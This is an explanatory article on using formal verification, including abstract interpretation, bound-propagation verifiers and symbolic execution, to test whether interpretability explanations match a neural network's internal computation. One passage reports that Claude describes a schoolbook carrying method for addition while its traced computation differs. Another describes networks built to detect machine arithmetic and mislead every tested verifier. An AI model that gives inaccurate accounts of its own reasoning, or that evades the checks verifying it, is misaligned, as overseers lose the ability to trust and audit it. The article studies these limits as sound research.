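# Can formal verification prove that an explanation matches a neural network's internal computation?

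## What would a proof that an explanation is faithful have to show?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified on every input in a given set. Testing runs the program only on samples, so it can miss inputs on which the program fails. Computer scientists developed formal verification for hardware and for programs that people write, and over roughly the past decade they have extended it to neural networks. Their methods include abstract interpretation, which runs a program on descriptions of whole sets of values, and symbolic execution, which runs it on symbols instead of numbers.

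A neural network is a program whose steps no programmer chose. Its behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Someone can read all the weights of an open network and still not know why it gives the answers it does. Interpretability researchers propose explanations, which are claims about why or how a network produces its output. They usually support an explanation with experiments on a limited number of inputs. A proof would cover all the inputs, but only if the explanation is stated as a mathematical claim, and most explanations are not when first written.

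### Networks and explanations

Much of the work on verification concerns ReLU networks, which pass a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, sums them and adds a constant. Many layers then apply ReLU, which returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation, and the neurons between the input and the output are the hidden neurons. Because ReLU is a straight line on either side of zero, the whole network is piecewise linear. Singh, Laurel and colleagues (2025), in *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, show that one can write such a network as a program without loops, with one assignment per neuron, so methods for checking programs apply to it.

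A very small example takes a single number x and has two hidden neurons:

A(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Network A computes the absolute value of x. At x = 0.5, its hidden neurons have the values 0.5 and 0. At x = −0.5, they have the values 0 and 0.5. The output is 0.5 in both cases.

Some explanations of networks name input features, such as the pixels that led a classifier to label a photograph "car". Popular methods pick out the features that most influence the output but, as Singh and colleagues point out, do not guarantee that the explanation is robust.

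Other explanations identify a circuit, a part of the network that supposedly produces a behaviour. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from the company's language model Claude. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude activates a representation of Texas and combines it with one for the fact that the state's capital is Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas representation with a California one, the output changed to "Sacramento".

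The most ambitious explanations describe a whole algorithm. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add numbers modulo 59, as on a clock face with 59 hours. Some of these networks use a procedure the researchers call Clock, which places each number at an angle on a circle, adds the two angles and reads off the sum.

### The verification problem

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network for every input in a stated region. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, write the usual problem as one formula. For a network f, a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output, the verifier must decide whether

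for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x)).

For network A, P might be "x lies between −1 and 1" and Q "the output lies between 0 and 1". The region contains infinitely many numbers, so running the network on individual inputs can't prove that the property holds for all of them. A verifier can prove the property, return a counterexample (an input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q), or return "unknown".

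*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines two properties that describe how far to trust a verifier's answers. A verifier is sound if every property it reports as true is true. It is complete if it reports every true property as true, though it may need a lot of time to do so. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound but useless. A program that searches for counterexamples and reports a property as true whenever it finds none is complete but unsound, because the search may miss one.

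Proof requires soundness. Completeness is desirable but computationally demanding. Even for ReLU networks, common verification problems are NP-complete, which means no known method solves all of them quickly, and verifiers for large networks are usually incomplete. If such a verifier returns "unknown", the property may be false, or the verifier may be too weak to prove it.

### Five things the proof needs

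To state a claim about an explanation in the form "for all x, P(x) implies Q(f(x))", someone has to supply an exact description of the network, the explanation written in a formal language, a correspondence map, a set of inputs and a tolerance.

The proof has to specify the network's operations and arithmetic as well as its weights. Verifiers generally read networks from files in a format called ONNX. Its documentation says that convolution, a basic operation in image networks, "consumes an input tensor and a filter, and computes the output". Cordeiro and colleagues cite this as a sign that the format has no precise mathematical meaning. Most verifiers also treat a network as a function on real numbers, while computers round. In 64-bit floating-point arithmetic that rounds down, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 and 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1, so the order of additions matters. Szász and colleagues built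 networks that detect the order or precision of operations on the machine that runs them and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier in the experiment. A valid proof about the real-number network may therefore not hold for the network as deployed.

The explanation has to be in a formal language, because nobody can prove an English sentence until someone has formalised it. A standard benchmark, a network called ACAS Xu that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions, comes with nine properties that the software's engineers formulated. One is that the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft. To check this, a verifier needs numerical intervals for five measurements, including distance, angle and speed, and a constraint on the output. The translation can go wrong without anyone noticing. Cordeiro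 and colleagues describe the common shortcut of encoding a yes-or-no input as any number from 0 to 1, which makes the verifier check meaningless values such as 0.97. People have to judge whether the formal statement captures the English one, because no verifier checks this. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) set a useful standard for explanations that state an algorithm: they should be detailed enough to turn into code and run.

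A correspondence map is a rule that translates the network's internal activations into the quantities in the explanation. The Dallas explanation involves Texas and the Clock explanation involves angles, but the networks contain only lists of numbers, so without a map there is nothing inside them to compare the explanations with. It is not obvious which parts of a network the map should cover, though the simplest choice is to match the explanation to the network layer by layer. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) doubt that layers are the right units, because designers can often spread one computation over several layers or flatten several layers into one, and because researchers have found circuits that run across layers.

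The set of inputs is easy to write down for network A but hard for networks that take photographs or text. Ideally the set would contain the inputs that the network will receive in use, but in most cases no formula defines them. The usual substitute is a small region around each training example, so the proof covers only those regions.

An explanation that claims to match a trained network exactly will nearly always be false, so the proof has to allow some tolerance for error. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical work on matching high-level descriptions to low-level ones, treats faithfulness as a matter of degree and lets the way it is measured depend on the use. For safety reasons, some inputs may require a perfect match while others do not. The tolerance also has to be small enough to rule out some explanations. If a network's output always lies between 0 and 1, a tolerance of 1 admits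 every explanation that predicts a number in that range.

### Consistent and faithful

Even given these five things, one might try to prove either of two statements. An explanation is *consistent with the model* if its predicted outputs agree with the network's, within the tolerance, on the stated inputs. It is *faithful* if its steps correspond to the steps the network carries out.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the same distinction in different terms. They call agreement in outputs behavioural faithfulness. They define explanatory faithfulness as how closely the explanation's intermediate values match the network's activations at each layer, for inputs from a given distribution. Matching outputs are not enough for this if the explanation and the network use different algorithms to produce them. Many papers on circuits, however, use "faithful" to mean agreement in outputs alone.

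Claude correctly adds 36 and 59 to get 95. When asked how, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic traced the model's internal activity and instead found parallel paths, one that estimates the sum and another that works out the last digit. The schoolbook method gives the same answer as the model, but on this evidence it is not a faithful explanation of how the model computed it. The evidence is experimental, and Anthropic acknowledges that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

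A faithful explanation is not necessarily a good one. A record of every number a network computes on one input is about as faithful as an explanation can be, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe that it amounts to a formal proof that this input yields this output. But the record covers only that input, and it is very long for any sizeable network. The explanations worth proving are short and hold over many inputs.

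### Two networks with the same output

A second small network shows why the distinction matters for proof:

B(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1

When x lies between −1 and 1, x + 1 is never negative, so the formula reduces to 2 ReLU(x) − x. That equals x for positive x and −x for negative x. Over this range, B computes the absolute value, as A does, but with different hidden neurons. Outside this range, their outputs can differ. For example, at x = −2, A gives 2 and B gives 1.

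| x | Output of A and B | Hidden neurons of A | Hidden neurons of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | (0, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) |
| 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 1.5) |
| 1 | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 2) |

The explanation "it adds the positive and negative parts of x" can be formalised by defining p as the larger of x and 0, n as the larger of −x and 0, and the output as p + n. The natural correspondence map pairs the left hidden neuron with p and the right one with n. The inputs run from −1 to 1, and the tolerance can be zero. Both neurons match at every input in network A, but the right neuron in network B fails to match at x = 0.5, where n is 0 and the neuron's value is 1.5. The explanation therefore appears to describe A and not B, at least under this map, though a looser map that is allowed to combine the two neurons could change that result.

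A proof about outputs alone cannot distinguish the two networks, however good the verifier is. The postcondition Q refers only to the output, and A and B have the same output at every input in the set, so any Q that is true of A is also true of B. A sound and complete verifier would prove that the output equals p + n for both networks.

To separate them, the postcondition has to refer to the hidden neurons. Until recently, VNN-LIB, the field's standard language for such queries, could not do this. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) adds declarations that name intermediate values in the network, so that a query can constrain them. The verifier determines whether some input satisfies all of a query's conditions, so the user states the opposite of what they hope to prove. Here the user would ask for an x between −1 and 1 at which the right neuron differs from n. For network A no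 such x exists, and a verifier that establishes this has proved that the neuron matches n. For network B, x = 0.5 satisfies the query. A spot check at x = −0.5 would have missed the difference, because the hidden neurons of A and B agree there.

The choice of arithmetic matters even for networks this small. Over the real numbers, A and B give identical outputs for inputs from −1 to 1. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, at x = 10^−20, network A returns 10^−20, but network B returns 0 because the sum x + 1 rounds to 1. The networks then agree only to within a small tolerance. Gauderis and colleagues require an explanation to reproduce each component to within a tolerance, and argue that matching the components recovers the behaviour of the whole. But if the match is only approximate, the error at the output can be larger than the error in any component. In network B, an error of 0.1 in the left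 hidden neuron becomes 0.2 at the output, because the output multiplies that neuron's value by 2.

Trained networks differ in this way too. Some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained on addition modulo 59 used a procedure the researchers call Pizza instead of Clock. Pizza averages the two points on the circle instead of adding their angles, then determines which slice of the circle the average lies in. In their ideal form, both procedures give the highest score to the correct sum for every pair of numbers, so a proof about the final answer would fit either. But Pizza's scores, unlike Clock's, depend on the difference between the two numbers. In one network, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, and the Clock formula for about 75%. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that, despite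 these low-level differences, both kinds of network carry out a more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. An explanation at that level could be faithful to both kinds, while an explanation in terms of adding angles would be faithful only to Clock networks.

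## What can abstract interpretation certify about a network?

With abstract interpretation, a verifier can try to prove in a single calculation that the output of network A stays between 0 and 1 for every x between −1 and 1. Cousot and Cousot (1977) proposed the idea for ordinary programs in *Abstract interpretation*, to unify program analyses that had seemed unrelated. Most verifiers that can handle realistic neural networks now use some form of it.

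### Abstract elements and transformers

An abstract element describes a set of values. For example, "between −1 and 1" uses two numbers to describe infinitely many values. An abstract transformer is a rule that takes a description of an operation's possible inputs and returns a description of its possible outputs. The verifier needs a transformer for each kind of operation in the network, such as a weighted sum or a ReLU, and applies the transformers in the order the network performs the operations.

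A transformer is sound if the description it returns includes every value that the operation could really produce. Singh and colleagues write this condition as

T#(γ(D)) ⊆ γ(T(D)),

where D is an abstract element, γ(D) is the set of values it stands for, T# is the real operation and T is the transformer. Sound transformers remain sound when a verifier chains them together, so the description at the end contains every output that the network can give. If everything in that description satisfies the postcondition, the verifier has proved the property.

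The description may also contain values that the network never produces. *Abstract Interpretation and Applications in Security, Data Science, and Machine Learning* (Urban, 2025) illustrates this with a shopping bill. Four items cost €9.95, €35.85, €24.95 and €4.85. Rounded up to €10, €40, €25 and €5, they come to €80, while the true total is €75.60. The rounded total proves that €80 is enough, but it can't prove that €78 is enough, even though it is. Verification researchers call this kind of failed proof a false alarm.

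For programs in general, some false alarms are unavoidable. The overview *Abstract Interpretation* explains that no tool can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish all at once, because the underlying problem is undecidable. ReLU networks are an exception because they have a finite number of linear pieces. A verifier can in principle check each piece, though their number can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

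### Intervals

The simplest abstract element gives each neuron a lower and an upper bound. In network A, which computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), both x and −x lie in [−1, 1]. ReLU maps each interval to [0, 1], and adding the results gives [0, 2].

Network B computes 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1. Its left hidden neuron lies in [0, 1] and its right one in [0, 2]. Doubling the left interval gives [0, 2], subtracting the right one gives [−2, 2], and adding 1 gives [−1, 3].

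Both networks range over [0, 1], so both intervals are correct, but neither proves the property. The intervals for the hidden neurons are exact, and the error enters only when the verifier combines them. For A to reach 2, both hidden neurons would have to equal 1, which requires x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. For B to reach 3, the left neuron would have to equal 1, which requires x = 1, while the right neuron equals 0, which requires x = −1. The verifier doesn't rule out these cases because the intervals don't include the fact that both neurons depend on the same x. Better bounds for the individual steps would not help, because each step already uses the tightest interval possible.

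Urban's slides show the same failure in a small classifier with two inputs, each between 0 and 1. Interval analysis places the score of one class in [0, 10] and the score of the other in [−4, 4]. Because these ranges overlap, the analysis can't rule out that the label changes. When Urban writes each neuron as a linear expression in the inputs, the ranges shrink to [2, 8] and [−1, 1], which proves that the label is always the same.

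### Linear bounds

Two research groups developed a method, under the names DeepPoly and CROWN, that tracks such dependencies. It gives each neuron an interval and two linear expressions, one never above the neuron's value and one never below it. Computing a neuron's weighted sum adds no error, because a weighted sum of linear expressions is also linear. All the error comes from ReLU, which is not linear because it bends at zero.

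Suppose the input z to a ReLU lies between l and u. If l is at least 0, the neuron is always on and its output is exactly z. If u is at most 0, the neuron is always off and its output is exactly 0. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier encloses the bent curve between two straight lines:

az ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope a from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the curve. The lower line is valid because ReLU(z) is never less than az. When z is positive, ReLU(z) = z ≥ az, and when z is negative, ReLU(z) = 0 ≥ az.

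In network A, both neurons are unstable with l = −1 and u = 1. The upper line for ReLU(x) is (x + 1)/2 and the one for ReLU(−x) is (1 − x)/2. Their sum is

(x + 1)/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1.

The two x terms cancel, so the upper bound is 1, the true maximum. If the lower lines have slopes a and b, their sum is (a − b)x, with a minimum of −|a − b| over the region. This is 0 whenever the slopes are equal. The usual rule in DeepPoly sets each slope to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between the lines, and it gives both neurons of A the same slope. The verifier therefore obtains [0, 1] on the first attempt.

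In network B the right neuron is always on in this region, so the output is 2 ReLU(x) − x. The upper line gives (x + 1) − x = 1, again the true maximum. The lower line gives 2ax − x = (2a − 1)x, whose lowest value over the region is −|2a − 1|, or −1 when the slope a is 0 or 1. The verifier then computes the bounds [−1, 1] and must return "unknown".

These cancellations come from back-substitution, which replaces each neuron with its linear bound and continues back to the input. This is the most computationally intensive part of the method. For a single neuron, the computation grows in proportion to the number of layers and to the square of their width.

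### Better slopes and separate cases

Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid lower bound, so a verifier can search for the best one. The refinement α-CROWN does this by gradient ascent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment used to train networks, but it adjusts the slopes instead of the weights. For network B, it maximises the lower bound −|2a − 1|. Starting from a = 0, the bound rises from −1 as a increases and reaches 0 at a = 1/2, the only slope that proves the output is never negative. If the search stops early, the bound is looser but still valid. For example, stopping at a = 0.45 would prove that the output is at least −0.1.

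Slopes alone are often not enough in larger networks. Verifiers then split the problem into cases, a procedure called branch and bound. They pick an unstable neuron and handle the inputs that turn it on separately from those that turn it off, so the neuron is linear in each case. If the bounds prove the property in both cases, it holds everywhere. If they fail in one, the verifier splits that case again on another neuron.

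Splitting helps only if the verifier uses the fact that defines each case. In network B, when x is at least 0, the output 2 ReLU(x) − x becomes simply x. Earlier versions of CROWN had no way to include the condition x ≥ 0 in the calculation. They would take the lowest value of x over the whole region from −1 to 1 and return −1, as if no split had happened. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by attaching an adjustable number β, at least 0, to each split. For the case x ≥ 0, the verifier subtracts βx from the expression. Since x is not negative in this case, the subtraction can only lower the expression, so its minimum is still a valid lower bound. For network B the result is

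x − βx = (1 − β)x, with lowest value −|1 − β|.

At β = 0 the bound is −1, and at β = 1 it is 0, the exact value. The case x < 0 works the same way with the signs reversed. As with the slopes, any permitted β gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent finds a good one.

Wang and colleagues proved that their method combined with branch and bound is both sound and complete for ReLU networks. Once the verifier has split every unstable neuron, each case is a linear problem that the method solves exactly. If no input can produce a case's combination of active and inactive neurons, the bound grows without limit and the verifier discards that case. The combined tool, α,β-CROWN, won the field's annual competition in 2021.

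The following table compares the ranges that these methods prove for the two networks. The true range is [0, 1] for both.

| Method | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [0, 2] | [−1, 3] |
| Intervals, input range split at 0 | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] |
| Linear bounds, slope 0 | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| Linear bounds, slope 1/2 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
| Linear bounds, slope 0, split at 0 with β = 1 | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |

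Two networks that compute the same function can thus differ in how easy they are to verify. Intervals can verify network A after a single split, because one of its hidden neurons is then always 0. No finite number of splits is enough for network B. Even after cutting the positive half of the input range into pieces of width w, intervals still allow an output of −w on the piece next to zero. The difficulty also depends on the method. Zonotopes, another kind of abstract element, in effect use the slope u/(u − l), which is 1/2 here, so they give the exact range for both networks without any splitting.

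If a verifier fails to prove an explanation, the cause may be how the network arranges its arithmetic. Verifying A instead of B would not help, because a proof about A's hidden neurons does not apply to B's.

The choice of method makes a large difference on trained networks. The most common test is local robustness: whether a network gives the same label to every image that differs from a given one by at most ε in each pixel. Verified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which the verifier proves local robustness. Wang and colleagues measured it on 1,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. For one small network, plain linear bounds gave a verified accuracy of 15.8%. PRIMA, a method that bounds groups of neurons jointly, reached 59.8%, and β-CROWN reached 72.7%. Attacks that search for misleading images showed that the true figure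 could be no higher than 73.2%. The plain method therefore raised a false alarm on at least 56.9% of the images, because it could not prove that the network was robust on them when it was.

Wang and colleagues also compared running times on 100 robustness properties of a network for small colour photographs. A branch-and-bound verifier that used a general-purpose solver for linear problems took 2,368 seconds on average and left 36% of the properties undecided after an hour. β-CROWN averaged 118 seconds and left 3% undecided.

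### What the bounds say about hidden neurons

To bound the output, the verifier has to bound every neuron that feeds into it, so it also certifies facts about the inside of the network. For inputs from −1 to 1, both hidden neurons of A lie in [0, 1], while those of B lie in [0, 1] and [0, 2]. The bounds also prove that the right neuron of B is on for every input in this range, so ReLU has no effect there. This is a fact about how B computes its output.

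The bounds do not identify what a neuron represents. In both networks, the left hidden neuron computes the positive part of x, but the verifier establishes only that its value lies between the lower line and (x + 1)/2. A neuron that computed the straight line (x + 1)/2 would satisfy the same bounds. Singh and colleagues contrast neurons, which have no assigned meanings, with the variables in ordinary programs, which have meanings that a proof can refer to.

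If a person proposes a meaning, a verifier can test it. According to the explanation in the previous section, the right hidden neuron equals n, the larger of −x and 0. To check this, one can add a second ReLU that computes n next to the network and have the verifier bound the difference between the two. For network A the difference is zero, since both are ReLU(−x), but intervals give [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. Linear bounds, even with the best slope, only narrow this to [−1/2, 1/2], because the verifier encloses each ReLU in its own pair of lines and lets the two enclosures vary independently. Splitting the input range at 0 solves the problem, because both neurons are then linear with identical expressions on each side, and the difference is exactly 0.

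A verifier can therefore return "unknown" even when the explanation is true and the network contains an exact copy of the quantity it names. Some newer methods track differences directly. Singh and colleagues describe one called DiffPoly, which bounds how far a neuron's value can differ between two related runs of the same network. Its designers built it for properties that compare two inputs, such as "a larger house never gets a lower price".

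### Reading a robustness proof

One might also look for meaning in an existing proof instead of testing a meaning that a person proposes. If a verifier has proved that a network labels a digit robustly, the proof may contain hints about which parts of the image matter. The raw proof is unreadable because it consists of bounds on thousands of neurons. *Interpreting Robustness Proofs of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Singh and Singh, 2024) introduces ProFIt, a method for extracting something people can look at.

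ProFIt starts from the last hidden layer. For each neuron there, it takes the interval that the verifier computed over the whole region, which Banerjee and colleagues call a proof feature. It then looks for a small set of these that is sufficient, meaning that the verifier can still prove the property after setting the outgoing weights of all the other neurons in that layer to zero. Testing every possible set would take far too long, so ProFIt ranks the features by

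priority = |w| × max(|l|, |u|),

where w is the neuron's weight in the quantity that has to stay positive and [l, u] is its interval. This number is an upper limit on how much the verifier's final bound can change when the neuron is removed. ProFIt keeps the higher-ranked half of the features and tests whether they are sufficient. If they are, it discards the rest. If they are not, it keeps that half for good and repeats the procedure on the remainder. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the size of the layer.

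ProFIt visualizes the remaining features by calculating how the midpoint of each interval changes as the permitted disturbance of each pixel grows. For each feature, this produces a map of the image that highlights the pixels to which the feature is most sensitive.

Banerjee and colleagues applied this to networks for MNIST digits and for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, using the first 500 test images of each. The extracted sets were small. For an MNIST network with ordinary training, α-CROWN proved robustness for 459 images at ε = 0.02, and an average of 1.96 of the 100 features in the last hidden layer were sufficient for the proof. Ranking the features at random gave sets that averaged 20.31 features, and ranking them by gradient gave sets that averaged 5.25.

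They then compared the maps for networks with four kinds of training:

- *Standard training* only rewards correct labels. The top feature responded to the object in the image but also to parts of the background, which the researchers count as spurious.
- *Adversarial training* (PGD) adds images altered to fool the network. The maps showed less of the background.
- *Certified training* (CROWN-IBP) includes a verifier's bounds in the training objective, so that the finished network is easier to verify. The maps showed hardly any background, but parts of the object were missing too.
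- *Combined training* (COLT) uses adversarial examples and a verifier's bounds together. The maps left out most of the background and kept more of the object.

A valid proof of robustness can thus rest on features people would consider irrelevant. The standard network and the one with certified training may both have correct proofs for the same image at the same ε that depend on different parts of the image. A shorter proof is also not necessarily more meaningful. On MNIST at ε = 0.02, the network with certified training needed 6.16 features on average, about three times as many as the standard network.

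These results depend little on the verifier. When Banerjee and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, the top feature stayed the same in more than 95% of cases. The interpretation of the maps is less certain, because the researchers compared them by eye on selected images and no verifier certified that the highlighted pixels are the ones that matter. Treating the background as spurious is also debatable for digits. A 3 differs from an 8 partly in where the paper is blank, so a good classifier should use some blank pixels.

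A sufficient set can also fail as an explanation because ProFIt tests whether the pruned network has a property, not whether it has it for the same reason as the original. Take network B and the property that the output is never negative. Removing the right hidden neuron leaves 2 ReLU(x) + 1, which lies between 1 and 3, so the verifier can still prove the property and the left neuron counts as sufficient on its own. But in B itself, only the right neuron lowers the output, and the property holds because the left neuron compensates whenever x is positive. The sufficient set therefore omits the neuron that made the proof difficult.

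## What can symbolic execution show about how a network reaches its output?

Symbolic execution runs the network on symbols such as x. This yields a formula for the output and for every hidden neuron, whereas bounds only limit a neuron's value.

### Paths through a network

A program with if-statements can use different formulas for different inputs, so symbolic execution analyzes each path through the program separately. For each path, it builds a path condition, which the input must satisfy for the program to take that path. If the program reaches "if c" when the path condition is PC, the analysis follows both branches, with the condition "PC and c" on one and "PC and not c" on the other. A constraint solver, which searches for values that satisfy a set of conditions, can then rule out any path whose conditions contradict each other.

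Networks normally contain no if-statements. Gopinath, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Symbolic Execution for Deep Neural Networks*, got around this by translating each neuron into a few lines of code. A loop computes the weighted sum z, and the ReLU becomes a branch:

if z > 0, return z; otherwise return 0.

Each path through the translated program sets every neuron to either on or off. This combination of states is called the activation pattern, and each pattern corresponds to one path. A ReLU is linear once its state is fixed, so on each path the output is a single linear formula in the inputs, and the path condition is a list of linear inequalities, one per neuron.

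Network A, which computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), has two neurons and so four conceivable on-off patterns. The neurons can't both be on, because x and −x can't both be positive. Both are off only at x = 0. In the other two patterns, one neuron is on, and the output is y = x for positive x and y = −x for negative x. The table compares this with network B, which computes 2 ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1) + 1.

| Left and right neuron | Network A | Network B |
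|---|---|---|
| on, on | impossible | x > 0, output x |
| on, off | x > 0, output x | impossible |
| off, on | x < 0, output −x | −1 < x ≤ 0, output −x |
| off, off | x = 0, output 0 | x ≤ −1, output 1 |

Between −1 and 1, the two networks give the same outputs through different patterns, and their hidden neurons have different formulas. According to the explanation from the earlier sections, the right neuron equals n, the larger of −x and 0, so it should be 0 for positive x. It is 0 in A but x + 1 in B. Comparing the formulas path by path proves the claim for A and refutes it for B. This produces no false alarms because the analysis is exact.

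The difficulty is the number of paths. Each neuron has two states, so n neurons allow up to 2^n patterns, which is about a thousand for ten neurons and about a billion for thirty. Many of these patterns are usually impossible. For example, with one input and one hidden layer, each neuron switches at most once as the input increases, so there are at most n + 1 linear pieces. But the number of possible patterns rises steeply with more inputs and layers. This problem is known as path explosion, and it means any practical tool has to leave most paths out.

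### The formula for a single image

Gopinath and colleagues' tool, DeepCheck, follows only the path that one image takes through a network. They tried it on a small network that classifies MNIST digits with 92% accuracy. The network passes an image's 784 pixels through three hidden layers of ten neurons each and produces ten scores, one per digit.

While the image runs through the translated program, DeepCheck stores 784 coefficients for each neuron, which record how its value depends on each pixel. To get a neuron's coefficients, it takes the coefficients of the neurons in the layer before, multiplies them by the weights and adds them up. If the neuron is off, it sets them all to zero. For the score of the digit that the network chose, the result is

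score = C₁x₁ + C₂x₂ + … + C₇₈₄x₇₈₄ + a constant.

Running the program on an image shows which branch it takes at each neuron and proves that this path is possible, without any constraint solving. A solver is needed only to find other inputs that follow the same path. In 2018, according to Gopinath and colleagues, even a path condition with one unknown pixel could be difficult for solvers to handle.

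The formula is exact, apart from rounding, for every image with the same activation pattern. DeepCheck then uses it to rank pixels by importance, but the ranking is not exact, because the formula does not define importance. Gopinath and colleagues tried three measures: the coefficient, its absolute value, and the coefficient multiplied by the pixel's value. For one image of a 3, the top-ten lists for the first and third measures shared only one pixel. The coefficient alone ranked pixel 742 first, which is in the second-to-last row of the image, where digits rarely have any ink.

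They evaluated the rankings by eye on ten training images, one of each digit. The third measure followed the shape of the digit most closely. This is weak evidence that the network relies on those pixels, because multiplying by the pixel's value favours bright pixels, which in MNIST make up the digit. All three measures also cover only the score of the chosen digit. A pixel that raises the scores for 3 and 8 equally can have a large coefficient without affecting which of those two scores is higher.

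The formula is also guaranteed to hold only for inputs with the same pattern, so a coefficient of 0 does not mean that x is irrelevant. At x = −2, network B outputs 1 and the coefficient of x is 0, but moving x to 0 lowers the output to 0.

Coefficients can still be informative about nearby regions. In *Just-in-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-Type Networks*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) extracted such formulas from a larger MNIST network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons. For each image, they calculated how steeply the scores can change under its formula. They then attacked the 50 images with the steepest formulas and the 50 with the flattest, using a standard method that shifts every pixel slightly in the most damaging direction. The attack succeeded on all of the first group and 14% of the second. A shift of this size probably changes the activation pattern of many images,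 so the result is a statistical tendency that the formulas don't prove.

Duan and colleagues also compared the formulas with the network on 9,760 correctly classified test images and found an average difference of about one millionth. This confirms the formula at each image but not the boundaries of the region where it applies. Those boundaries depend on the inequalities in the path condition, and the comparison would not detect an error in those inequalities. In their appendix, Duan and colleagues tell users to flip a sign if they find the inequality for "off" neurons wrong in the released code.

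### Rules that cover many paths

A complete activation pattern may fit very few images. *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) describes a tool of the same name that looks for rules about only some of the neurons in one layer:

for all x, if these neurons are on and those are off, then the output has property P.

Such a rule covers every path that agrees with it on the listed neurons. It can also distinguish networks with identical outputs. For example, the rule "if the right neuron is off, the output equals x", for inputs from −1 to 1, is true of network A, where the right neuron is off whenever x is at least 0. The rule is false of network B, where that neuron is off only at x = −1 and the output there is 1, not −1.

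Prophecy finds its rules by running the network on many inputs, recording which neurons in the chosen layer are on, and training a decision tree to predict the network's output from this record. A decision tree is a sequence of yes-or-no questions that leads to an answer. If all the training inputs that follow a route through the tree have the same output, that route becomes a candidate rule. Newer versions can also compare a neuron's value with a threshold.

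A rule that fits the data may still be false, so Prophecy uses a solver called Marabou to search for a counterexample. If Marabou shows that there is none, the rule is proved for the region searched. That region is smaller than the rule suggests, because Prophecy searches only within the range of values that each pixel and each neuron in the layer takes across the training inputs that satisfy the rule. If the proof fails, Prophecy shrinks the region and tries again. In the last attempt the region is a single training image, for which the proof always succeeds. A report that Prophecy proved a rule is therefore of little use unless it also gives the region.

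Gopinath and colleagues demonstrated this on an MNIST network with two convolutional layers followed by layers of 32 and 10 neurons. They describe two attempts at proof:

- *A rule for the digit 2* specifies the on/off state of 15 neurons in the layer of 32. It covers 917 training images, about 16% of the 2s that the network classifies correctly. After 20 minutes, Marabou had proved that the network never prefers any digit from 4 to 9 within the region, but it ran out of time on 0, 1 and 3.
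- *A rule for the digit 5* sets thresholds for the layer of 10 and covers 4,332 training images, about 81% of the correctly classified 5s. Marabou proved it in 15 seconds.

The second result explains less, although it looks much stronger. The layer of 10 neurons is the network's last, with one neuron per digit. The rule requires neuron 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit for each of the others, which is below 1,800 for all but one. This is close to saying that the network answers 5 when its score for 5 is the highest. The rule for 2 is more informative about the inside of the network, but its proof is incomplete.

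Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. They used CLIP to tell cars from trucks and looked for rules that predict when its answer is right. The tool took 81 seconds to produce rules from 263,168 activations in one layer. They tested these rules on new images but did not try to prove them. The main rule for correct answers uses six neurons and was right every time on the training images, but only 67% of the time on the test images. The reported percentages imply that CLIP classified 100 of the test images correctly and 49 incorrectly. Always predicting "correct" would also have been right 67% of the time, so the rule had no predictive value on new images. Rules inferred from data need a proof or a test against such a baseline before they can serve as explanations.

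### Exact answers over a chosen region

Another way to avoid path explosion is to restrict the inputs. *SyReNN* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) finds every linear piece of a network along a line or across a flat two-dimensional slice of its input space. A line between two photographs, for example, contains all the blends of the two. The whole network may have an enormous number of linear pieces, but a line or slice may cross only a few of them.

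SyReNN works through the network layer by layer. It starts with the whole slice as one polygon. Whenever the input to a neuron is positive at some corners of a polygon and negative at others, it cuts the polygon along the line where that input is zero. When no cuts remain to be made, the network is linear on every polygon. Sotoudeh and Thakur illustrate the result with a network of three neurons and one input:

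f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x).

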